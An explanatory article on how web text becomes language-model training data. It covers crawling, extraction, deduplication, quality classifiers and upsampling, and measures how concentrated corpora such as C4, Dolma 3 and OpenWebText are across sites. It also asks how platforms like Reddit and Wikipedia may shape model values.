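# How the concentration of web training data in a few platforms shapes model values

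## How web text becomes a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers make one by showing a neural network trillions of tokens (usually words or parts of words) and adjusting it to better predict the next one. Most of these tokens come from the public web. Some sites, including Wikipedia, Reddit, question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and the large news sites, count for more in that text than their size suggests. Several of them are platforms, where many users write the text under shared rules, ranking and moderation.

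Platforms differ in who writes on them, what moderators delete and what readers reward. The questions are how concentrated the training text is and whether a platform's rules, incentives and users affect model values. "Model values" here means the regularities that tests measure in a model's stances, moral judgements, preferences and tone, whether or not the model has inner convictions. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, trace human judgement to the people whose posts fill the training text (often without their knowledge), the developers who define "quality", and the annotators who label data and rank a model's answers. Platforms matter most for the posts, but they also influence the definition of quality.

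### One comment, from posting to training

Reddit has more than 130 million daily users (Van der Sar, *Reddit’s Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*) and consists of communities called subreddits. If someone there asks whether to lend money to a brother and a stranger answers, both posts are subject to two layers of rules. Reddit describes these layers in a report to the state of California on the third quarter of 2023. Its employees enforce a sitewide policy, while volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of each community. Volunteers do most of the moderating. Among items flagged as possibly hateful and later removed, moderators or filters they had configured acted first in 59% of cases. Community rules vary a great deal. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) covers 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities.

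If the answer stays up, readers vote on it. *What Is Reddit?* explains that the highest-scoring comments appear first by default, while posts are ranked by age as well as score, so the newer of two posts with a score of 8 ranks higher. A score is an imperfect record of what a community thinks. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) cites experiments suggesting that minor manipulations can shift people's decisions and opinions.

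Next, a crawler has to copy the page. Most open training corpora come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that gathers more than two billion pages about once a month. Its crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states what crawlers may fetch. It uses harmonic centrality to decide which addresses to fetch first. A site's score is the sum, over all other sites, of one divided by the number of links on the shortest path from that site. Sites that many others link to, directly or through a few intermediate sites, therefore tend to be crawled earlier. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit is restricting what people can see without logging in, and the same limits may apply to crawlers without an account.

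The archive holds web pages with their menus, adverts and code, so an extraction program, or extractor, has to pull out the text. The choice of extractor changes which sites survive. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same pages and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one extractor. One extractor looks for full English sentences, while another also tries to keep lists, tables and comments, a difference that could determine whether a short forum reply is kept. The results also differ by web domain, the host name a page comes from, such as en.wikipedia.org. For about a quarter of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. Scores on standard language tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would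 not notice these differences.

Then most of the documents disappear. The Allen Institute for AI has documented the whole process for its open model Olmo 3, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the counts:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
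| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The rules account for most of the loss. About three quarters of the documents that pass them are then removed as copies or near-copies, because crawlers revisit the same sites and sites copy one another. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that only 22.4% of the documents in another pipeline remained after exact copies were removed. Removing copies takes away the extra weight that a popular text would otherwise have. It also makes it harder to tell where text came from. Ettinger and colleagues kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, so the remaining copy can come from a site that reposted the text.

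The remaining pages go through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects which ones to keep. Ettinger and colleagues sorted theirs into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by a classifier's score. In one of their examples, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. Some developers also filter by content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model that screens web pages for text that the developers' policy prohibits.

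Developers then combine the web pages with other sources. A source is any labelled part of a corpus, such as one site, one platform or "books". The developers of Olmo 3 set the proportions by training many very small models on different mixtures, fitting equations that predict test results from the mixture, and searching for the mixture with the best predicted average. The tests covered skills such as question answering, mathematics and coding. The chosen mixture of web text heavily favoured science, technology and software, which left a smaller share for personal advice on subjects such as family and money.

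In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole mix, which was about 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage of training on selected text, some of it adapted from Reddit. The developers picked academically relevant subreddits and had a different model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. This rewriting presumably preserves the facts better than the tone.

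The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example dialogues, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for good results. Both the web text and the post-training shape the finished assistant's answers, and testers cannot tell from the answers alone which is responsible.

### How a platform gains weight

The most obvious way a platform influences a model is through its size, since a platform that supplies many pages supplies many of the training tokens. Pages are spread unevenly across the web. In one sample of Common Crawl, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo et al., 2025) found 18,500 web domains with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer.

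A developer can also upsample a source, which means showing it to the model more often than its size warrants, usually to improve test results. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models to find out which kinds of page would help with two popular benchmarks. For MMLU, which tests broad academic knowledge, the best mixture favoured academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it strongly favoured tutorials. A developer who wants a better MMLU score may therefore give forums more weight without having any opinion about forums. Rewriting a platform's posts as exercises works in much the same way.

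A platform's least visible influence on a language model comes through the quality filter. If developers train a classifier to recognise pages that resemble a certain platform, or pages that its users approved of, that platform becomes the standard for judging text from other sites. Its own pages may be a tiny part of the corpus (Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix), so counting tokens per site would not show this influence at all.

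### What a platform might pass on

Moderation rules affect a model mainly by removing text from its training data. Reddit's policy forbids harassment and promoting hate based on identity, though it says that downvoting or disagreeing with someone, even strongly, is not harassment. The text that remains contains fewer slurs and threats than Reddit's users wrote, but it can still contain some. Users had already viewed the hateful items that Reddit removed in that quarter of 2023 about 462 million times, and a crawler could have copied them before moderators took them down.

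Engagement incentives affect what people write. Where votes decide which posts get read, writers have reason to please the community's voters and to post early. A model trained on this writing might pick up its tone, such as confidence or a readiness to agree, more than its opinions. Because downvoted comments can stay on the page, votes would influence the model only by changing what people write, unless a developer also uses the scores to select text.

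Web text also carries the outlook of its writers, which reflects their countries, ages, politics and religion. This would be true even of a site with no moderators or voting. Filters narrow the range of outlooks further, as when the developers of Olmo 3 kept only English documents.

The effects of a subreddit's rules, votes and membership are hard to separate. A strict rule removes certain comments, but it also drives away the people who would have written them and attracts others, who then vote. If a model trained on a subreddit reflects its politics, any of the three could be the cause. Separating their effects requires text from a community where one of them changed while the other two stayed roughly the same.

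### How researchers measure model values

Researchers often compare a model's answers with those of human respondents on opinion surveys made for people, especially the World Values Survey. Small changes of wording can change the result. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which uses items from such surveys, models sometimes gave different distributions of answers depending on whether "God" was capitalised or whether "organisation" was spelled with an s or a z. The study therefore put each question in 6 to 20 versions and pooled the answers. The response format also matters. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), answers on a scale from 0 to 100 clustered around a few values when the model had to choose in steps of ten, and spread out when it could name any number. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) treats each chat session as comparable to one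 respondent, which is an assumption, since every session comes from the same model.

Some tests give the model policy statements, such as "the government should cap rents", and require it to agree or disagree. This forced choice can produce a leaning that free text would not show. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which reviews fourteen tests of values and cultural orientation, mentions spot checks in which GPT-4 took no side in five of six free-text answers. It also cites work that found stronger cultural effects when the fixed options were removed, so the direction of the distortion is in dispute.

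Moral dilemmas offer two or more courses of action, often with no agreed right answer, and the layout of the options can determine which one a model chooses. LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and option D 15.8% on a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions balanced so that no letter should have had an advantage. When a model has no firm view on a dilemma, this kind of bias can be mistaken for a moral preference. Swapping the options and averaging the results removes much of the bias but requires more runs.

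Personality questionnaires measure how a model describes itself. *Style over Story* (2025) cites evidence that these self-descriptions shift under irrelevant changes to the prompt. They may also bear little relation to how the model behaves. Didenko and colleagues report that in STONIC, which tests models' values in several formats, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04, close to zero.

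Toxicity scores come from software that rates the model's writing for insults, threats and similar content, so they don't rely on the model to describe itself. But the ratings depend on who labelled the software's training examples. The software can give a low score to politely worded contempt and a high score to a history lesson that quotes a slur.

Only three of the fourteen tests came with any statistic on the reliability of their results. Didenko and colleagues ran their own test on twenty models, and on eleven of them also in a Russian translation. Scores could move by more than a fifth of the scale when the role, topic or language changed, but the models compared stayed in broadly the same order. A claim that one model leans further than another on the same test is therefore more trustworthy than a claim about where either model stands.

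### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether platforms shape model values. The weakest is a count of how much training text came from each platform. It can show that a model was trained on a lot of Reddit text, but not how that text affected the model.

If a model's answers resemble those of a platform's users more than those of other people, the platform may have shaped the model. But this correlation could also arise because the same views are common elsewhere in the corpus, or because post-training introduced them.

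Researchers can compare what models learn from bodies of text that differ in a known way, such as an encyclopedia written under state censorship and one written without it. This brings them closer to identifying a cause, but the two encyclopedias will also have different authors and cover different subjects, which could also affect what the models learn.

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove, add or reweight one part of the training data and compare the resulting models. Ettinger and colleagues used a version that needs less compute when choosing text for Olmo 3. They continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and compared its scores with those of a model trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The same design would directly test a platform's effect on model values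 if the candidate source were text from that platform and the models were then tested on values. The main obstacle is compute, since each source tested needs at least one more training run. Developers therefore try most mixtures on small models (30 million parameters each in the search for the Olmo 3 mixture, against 32 billion in the largest finished model), and an effect on values in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

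## How much text the largest sites supply

If a training corpus records the address of each page, researchers can count how much text each site supplies and test the common assumption that a handful of sites supply much of it. The counts show which platforms are large enough to influence a model through size alone.

### Two ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the top-site share, the fraction of all tokens that comes from the largest site or the largest few. The effective number of sources takes every site into account. To calculate it, square each site's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total. Take a tiny corpus of 100 tokens from five sites:

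| Site | Tokens | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| E | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The top site supplies 50% of the tokens and the top two supply 70%. The effective number of sources is 1 / 0.32, or about 3.1, so the corpus is roughly as concentrated as one divided equally among three sites. If each of the five sites had supplied 20 tokens, the effective number would have been 5.

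If a developer upsamples site C by showing it to the model three times, the corpus grows to 120 tokens, A's share falls to 42%, and the effective number rises to 3.6. The corpus has become less concentrated by both measures, but C's share has risen from 10% to 25%. Anyone interested in a particular platform therefore needs to know its share after upsampling.

The effective number is always at least one divided by the largest share. If the largest site has 1% of the tokens, the effective number is at least 100, however the rest is divided. This bound is useful when only the largest site's share is known.

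### The largest sites in C4

The corpus that outsiders have studied most closely is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers made it by filtering Common Crawl's English pages from April 2019, and used it to train a model called T5. They released the scripts but not the text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published a copy and counted the tokens from each site. They found 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, where a document is the text from one web address. (Their introduction mistakenly calls these 365 million "domains". The number of web domains is about 15.7 million.)

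The site with the most tokens was patents.google.com, where Google publishes patents from around the world. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of that text was probably machine-translated. The 25 largest sites also included Wikipedia, several newspapers, publishers of open-access science, the document library Scribd and the investment site Fool.com. Few of them were among the 25 most visited sites on the web at the time.

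The Washington Post (2023) ranked the sites again with help from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. Its reporters first combined the mobile and language versions of each site, so that all of Wikipedia counted as one. This reduced 15.7 million domains to 15.1 million. Google's patent site still came first, followed by Wikipedia and Scribd. Five of the top ten were news outlets, led by the New York Times in fourth place.

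Apart from Wikipedia, the platforms that people usually worry about did not stand out. The blogging platform Medium ranked 46th, and Stack Overflow was not among the ten largest technology sites. Facebook and Twitter prohibit scraping, so most training corpora contain little from them. The ranking included notorious forums, but a ranked site can supply very little text. The message board 4chan ranked 4,339,889th, which implies a few thousand tokens at most.

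### How large is the largest site?

The published figures for patents.google.com are hard to reconcile. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) examined ten corpora, including C4, and counted each site's documents and tokens separately. In one passage they call patents.google.com the most common domain in C4, with less than 0.05%, but don't specify the unit. In another they name the New York Times as the most common, with less than 0.05% of web pages.

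Both statements can be true if the New York Times has the most pages and Google's patent site has the most tokens. The 0.05% would then refer to documents in both cases. Dodge and colleagues' count of patents by country, which totals 90,671 patents, or 0.025% of C4's documents, supports this reading. If the 0.05% were a share of tokens, it would come to 78 million tokens, or about 860 per patent, which is too low because patents usually run to several thousand words.

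If the average patent has between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, the patent site supplies roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of the tokens in C4. Every other site is smaller, so the effective number of sources is at least 170, and probably far higher. A handful of sites therefore supplies only a small share of C4.

The text in C4 is very unevenly divided among domains. Elazar and colleagues report that the median domain has 964 tokens, about the length of a short article, while each of the top 1% has more than 137,000. Their figures also imply that the largest quarter of domains supplies at least 87% of the tokens, but that quarter contains 3.9 million domains, none of which supplies much of the text on its own.

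Nominally separate sites can still have a lot in common. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Pages aren't always hosted where they are written, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but such cases are unlikely to account for gaps this large. The Washington Post found a similar pattern among the 20 largest religious sites, of which 14 were Christian (not counting one Mormon site and one run by Jehovah's Witnesses) and one was Muslim.

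### Whose text the word blocklist removed

C4's composition also depends on what its developers removed. One of their filters excluded every page containing any entry from a public list of 402 English terms and one emoji. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. To isolate this filter's effect, Dodge and colleagues built a second version of C4 using all the other filters.

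The blocklist removed about 8% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as those that stayed, as expected when a single word can trigger removal, since a long page has more chances to contain one.

Much of the removed text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or the care of infants.

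The filter was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

For dialect, the researchers used a model that other linguists had trained on 60 million tweets from known locations, combined with census data. It assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled:

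| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English and only 0.07% in African American English. The removal rate implies that African American English made up only about 0.11% of pages before the blocklist was applied, so most of the shortage came from the web itself, the crawler or the other filters. The labels describe a page's dialect, not its author's race, so a Black journalist who writes in standard newspaper English would normally count as White-aligned. The model that assigned the labels was trained on tweets and may misjudge longer and more formal pages.

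Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to work worse on text by and about these groups, and they advised against blocklists. They did not compare models trained with and without the blocklist, so their audit can't establish whether the filter changed any model's values. It does show that one simple rule can change whose writing a model is trained on, even when no platform is involved.

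### Newer English corpora

C4 comes from a single crawl and is small by current standards. Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, is almost 40 times as large. Later crawls also draw on a very large number of sites, as in the sample that Wettig and colleagues studied. Elazar and colleagues report that mC4-en, the English part of a corpus covering crawls up to August 2022, contains 62 million domains, with a median of 1,448 tokens per domain. The one clear exception in mC4-en is google.com, which supplied over 5% of the documents. In Dolma 3, by contrast, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens, or about 2.4 billion.

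Recent corpora differ more visibly in their topics. *CuraWeb* compares 50 million documents from each of several corpora, sorted into 26 topics such as health, science and shopping. Its measure is entropy, which is higher when documents are spread more evenly. Raising two to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally common topics, similar in spirit to the effective number of sources:

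| Corpus | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl before filtering | 4.442 | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 20.8 |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 19.8 |
| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 19.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 4.086 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 13.3 |

FineWeb-Edu, whose developers selected pages for educational value, is the narrowest, with almost half of its documents in three topics. The Dolma 3 row is less certain than the others because the paper's citation for that dataset is a 2024 description of the original Dolma. The ranking also depends on how finely the topics are divided. With 105 topics instead of 26, unfiltered Common Crawl has lower entropy than DCLM.

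General English crawls draw their text from a wide range of sites. Filtering them for quality can narrow their topics without making any one site dominant, because thousands of sites publish lessons or health advice.

### Where a few sources do dominate

Concentration is much higher when developers choose the sources by name. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Dodge and colleagues list a training mix of, in rounded figures, 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% WebText2, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% English Wikipedia. WebText2 contains pages that were linked to and rated highly on Reddit, so Reddit users influenced which pages were included even though other people wrote most of them.

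These percentages are far from proportional to size. The Common Crawl part had about 400 billion tokens, so in a proportional mix Wikipedia would have needed 20 billion tokens to reach 3%, and WebText2 almost 150 billion to reach 22%. English Wikipedia has only a few billion, and an open reproduction of the Reddit-linked pages OpenAI used for its previous model, GPT-2, has 7.8 billion. OpenAI must therefore have given a page from either source several times the weight of an ordinary crawled page.

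GPT-3's training mix has an effective number of sources of about 2.4 if Common Crawl is counted as one source. The number would be far higher if each website in Common Crawl were counted separately, so an effective number is only meaningful when it is clear what counts as one source.

The Pile, an open corpus built from 22 chosen sources, also upsamples most of them, from one and a half times for film subtitles to three times for Wikipedia. As a result, more than 60% of its documents are duplicates. Upsampling has not always given Wikipedia a large share, though. Wikipedia makes up 3% of GPT-3's training mix but about 0.04% of Dolma 3.

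RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus that Meta used to train its first LLaMA model, combines crawled web pages with text from specific sources, including arxiv.org, where scientists post papers before publication. Elazar and colleagues write that arxiv.org accounts for more than 12% of RedPajama's documents, but this cannot be right. The corpus has 930 million documents, so 12% would be about 112 million papers, many times more than the site has ever hosted.

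The figure is more likely a share of tokens, because scientific papers are long. It may also cover only the part of RedPajama with recorded addresses. RedPajama contains a copy of C4, and RedPajama's domain count (15,658,463) is almost identical to that of C4 alone (15,668,300), which suggests that most of RedPajama's other crawled pages had no recorded address. If so, the site's share of the whole corpus would be well below 12%, although even 2% would be several times the share that Google's patent site supplies in C4.

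Specialised corpora can be concentrated without any upsampling. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus from the websites of German universities and other institutions that award doctorates. The crawler started from about 150 web domains. In the web-page part of the corpus, which excludes PDFs, eight hosts supplied 33.4% of the tokens and 37 supplied half. These figures put the effective number of sources at no more than 56, compared with at least 170 for C4. The real difference is probably larger, because Idahl and colleagues counted each subdomain as a separate host, so they counted a university with several subdomains more than once.

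Long documents account for much of this concentration. The largest host supplied 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents, an average of more than 200,000 tokens per document, which is the length of a very long book. The eight largest hosts together had only 4.5% of the documents, so counting documents alone would miss most of the concentration. Among the PDFs, which are long on most sites, the top eight hosts had about 12% of both the documents and the tokens.

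Concentration is most extreme in small languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots into separate corpora for 1,868 non-English combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, or about 70%, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Most of these corpora are tiny. Only 474 of the 1,868 have more than a thousand documents, and many have fewer than 20, so the 70% is a share of languages, not of the total text. The method may also exaggerate the pattern. Penedo and colleagues used software to identify the language of each page, and for many languages the only clean text available to train that software was the Bible. It may therefore recognise a Bible translation more reliably than a local forum in the same language. Either way, a model trained on such a corpus would learn the language mainly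 from scripture and encyclopedia articles. It is unclear whether this would affect the values the model expresses in that language, because most models also learn from languages with much more text.

### What site counts miss

Counting text by web address can split one platform into many sites. C4 contains more than half a million personal blogs from services such as WordPress, Tumblr, Blogspot and LiveJournal. Together they supply 3.8% of the tokens that The Washington Post could assign to a category, several times the estimated share of the largest single site. Many of these blogs have their own subdomain, so a ranking by address lists them as thousands of small, unrelated sites, even though blogs on the same service share its rules and design.

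The same text can also appear under many addresses. In OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, the most repeated document is a notice that visitors must register before they log in. It appears 1.8 million times, and Elazar and colleagues found many other near-identical pages from the forum software phpBB. Each copy counts towards the site that displayed it. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites also count towards those sites, so Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 probably understates how much Wikipedia text the models were trained on.

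A site's share of the data does not show what attitudes its text contains. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions comparing people of 15 ethnicities, such as which of two women in a class was a bad driver, and gave it no information that could settle the answer. The model's answers were among the most favourable for people described as "Jewish" and among the least favourable for those described as "Arab".

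The researchers then looked at the emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. Replacing one outlet with the other would change how the corpus describes Arabs, even though the effective number of sources would hardly change.

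Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. They chose the two groups because the model's answers about them differed so much, and they did not retrain the model on different articles. UnifiedQA also had further training after C4, which could have contributed to the bias.

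## How platforms decide which other pages are kept

Developers sometimes use a platform's links, votes or articles to judge pages from other sites. Counting how much data comes from each site does not measure this influence, so several research groups have rebuilt or rerun the filters and examined which pages they keep.

### Pages that Reddit users voted for

OpenAI made WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A page qualified if a post linking to it had at least three upvotes. WebText contained the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them. OpenAI did not release WebText, so researchers study OpenWebText, an open reproduction with about 8.7 million pages.

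Three upvotes is a low threshold. One person has to think a page is worth posting, and a few others have to agree, perhaps after reading only the headline. Their votes show that the link interested them, not that the page is accurate or well written.

This rule especially favors news. In *Know thy corpus!*, Sharoff (2020) identified the main topics of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a crawl of British websites, using an algorithm that groups words by how often they occur together. Three of the six largest topics in OpenWebText were current news, much of it American: one on crime and the courts, one on the investigation into Donald Trump and Russia, and one on elections and the Middle East. "Trump" was about the 144th most common word in OpenWebText, ahead of "since" and "day". Music was the largest topic in the other two corpora.

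*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ten largest sites supply 10.6% of OpenWebText's pages. Nine of the ten are news outlets, led by the BBC and the Guardian with 1.5% each. The New York Times has 1.1%, more than 20 times its share of pages in C4. Just 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supply 75% of its pages.

Reddit's voters were an unusual group. In 2016, 71% of users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal while 19% called themselves conservative, according to figures cited by Gururangan and colleagues. But these users mostly linked to professional journalism, including the right-leaning Daily Mail, which was among the ten largest sites. WebText therefore reflects their choice of subjects and outlets more directly than their own opinions or style.

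### How a classifier filter works

Votes cover only the pages that someone has posted. To judge billions of others, developers train a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, which worked as follows:

1. Choose "good" examples. The rebuilt version used 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books.
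2. Choose examples for comparison. These were 240 million words of unselected text from Common Crawl.
3. Train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. It learns a weight for each word or short phrase, positive if the phrase is more typical of the good examples and negative if it is more typical of the crawl.
4. Score every page and keep those with high scores.

To score a page, the classifier adds up the weights of its words and converts the total *t* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The rebuilt classifier sorted 91.7% of its test text correctly.

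A page scores highly if its wording is closer to the good examples than to the average crawled page. No step checks whether the page is true or well argued. Developers use the scores differently. OpenAI sampled pages at random with odds that depended on the score, so some low-scoring pages got into GPT-3's training text. Others set a fixed cutoff or keep a fixed share of pages, such as the top 10%.

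### What counts as a good example

Developers have made very different choices in the first step. The older filters in this table come from a list in Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, while Wettig and colleagues describe the last two:

| Filter | Good examples |
|---|---|
| CCNet | Wikipedia |
| GPT-3 | Pages linked from Reddit, Wikipedia and books |
| The Pile | Pages linked from Reddit |
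| LLaMA | Pages that Wikipedia articles cite |
| DCLM | Chatbot conversations and posts from a subreddit |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that a language model rated as educational |

CCNet, a set of tools for cleaning Common Crawl, scores pages using a simple language model trained on Wikipedia, not a classifier. Pages that the model predicts well resemble Wikipedia and get a good score.

DCLM is an open corpus and a competition in selecting training data. Its examples of good text are mostly conversations with GPT-4, along with posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu was built with a small model trained to imitate Llama 3's ratings of the educational value of web pages. This method doesn't name any platform as the standard, but Llama 3's ratings may partly reflect what it learned from Wikipedia and similar sites.

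Filters trained on the same examples of good text can favor different pages. Lucy and colleagues compared a classifier and a CCNet-style filter, both trained on Wikipedia. The correlation between their average scores for 50 topics was only 0.38. The classifier gave its highest scores to research, film and music, while the CCNet-style filter gave its highest to law.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that classifier filters work by discarding the worst pages, and that the remaining pages do not closely resemble the good examples. The classifiers can also pick up irrelevant features, such as text length. So a filter trained on Reddit posts won't produce a corpus that reads like Reddit, but it can still change which sites and kinds of page are kept.

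### One pool of pages, several filters

The clearest comparison is in *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied different filters to the same pool of Common Crawl pages. One filter, the paper's own PreSelect, is based on the idea that a page is useful for training if better models predict its text better.

To find such pages, the researchers took 300 pages from each of the 3,000 most common web domains and measured how well six Llama models predicted each page. A page's score is the fraction of the 15 possible pairs of models in which the model with the better benchmark results also predicted the page better, so a page that fits this pattern in 12 pairs scores 0.8. The researchers then trained a classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring pages and 200,000 of the lowest-scoring ones, and used it to select pages from the whole pool.

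The table gives each site's share of the characters in the selected text. Shum and colleagues list only the 15 largest sites for each filter, so "at most" marks a site outside that list.

| Site | Random sample | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | PreSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.36% | 0.85% | 0.44% | 3.12% |
| Reddit | at most 0.06% | at most 0.06% | 0.53% | at most 0.16% |
| Stack Overflow | at most 0.06% | at most 0.06% | 0.46% | 0.38% |
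| Physics Forums | at most 0.06% | at most 0.06% | 0.59% | at most 0.16% |
| The Guardian | 0.12% | at most 0.06% | at most 0.23% | at most 0.16% |
| FanFiction.net | 0.12% | at most 0.06% | at most 0.23% | 0.74% |
| 15 largest sites together | 1.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 7.6% |

The filters in these experiments normally kept a tenth of the pool, so if a site's share stayed the same, about a tenth of its text passed. Wikipedia's share under PreSelect is 8.7 times its share of the random sample, so PreSelect kept roughly 87% of Wikipedia's text. FineWeb-Edu kept about 24% of it and DCLM about 12%. DCLM kept at least 80% of Reddit's text, since Reddit's share rose from no more than about 0.06% to 0.53%.

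DCLM's filter increased the shares of many discussion sites. Its top 15 sites include four from the Stack Exchange network, which together supply 1.7% of the text, almost four times as much as Wikipedia. Slashdot and Hacker News, two technology news forums, are also in the top 15.

PreSelect raised Wikipedia's share the most, even though Shum and colleagues did not choose it as their example of good text. This may be because the benchmarks used to rank the six models test factual knowledge, and a model with more of that knowledge also predicts encyclopedia articles better. PreSelect also greatly raised the shares of fan fiction and two erotic story sites, Nifty (from 0.11% to 0.69%) and Literotica (from 0.06% to 0.45%).

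Selecting whole sites had a larger effect. The researchers also tested a method that ranks web domains and takes all the text from the best ones until it has enough, which took about 1,500 domains. The Guardian's share rose from 0.12% to 1.12%, and Wikipedia dropped out of the top 15.

### The words that raise a page's score

DCLM's classifier is simple enough for researchers to see why forums do well. Shum and colleagues calculated the influence of each word by passing it through the classifier alone and subtracting the output for "bad" from the output for "good". The numbers have no natural unit, but they can be compared with one another:

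| Raises the score | Influence | Lowers the score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 672 | Comment | −466 |
| Answer: | 620 | Posted | −450 |
| assistant. | 567 | Post | −443 |
| Edit: | 566 | Comments | −377 |
| Question: | 448 | Click | −240 |
| ELI5 | 419 | Buy | −223 |

"Assistant." probably comes from the chatbot conversations. "ELI5" is the subreddit's abbreviation, which its users put in question titles, and Reddit users commonly write "Edit:" to mark a change to a post. "Why", "Question:" and "Answer:" could come from either source. Most of the words that lower the score come from blog and shop templates.

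PreSelect's classifier seems to recognise platforms in a similar way. The words that raise its score include "Retrieved" and "Cite", which are common in Wikipedia's footnotes. They also include a run-together form of "share" and "improve", two links that used to appear under every Stack Exchange post. A classifier can learn to recognise a site from the standard wording around its articles and posts, as well as from what people write there.

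The effect extends to sites that are too small to appear in any ranking. Wettig and colleagues sorted a similar pool by kind of page and measured how two of the filters changed the mix:

| Kind of page | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
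| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

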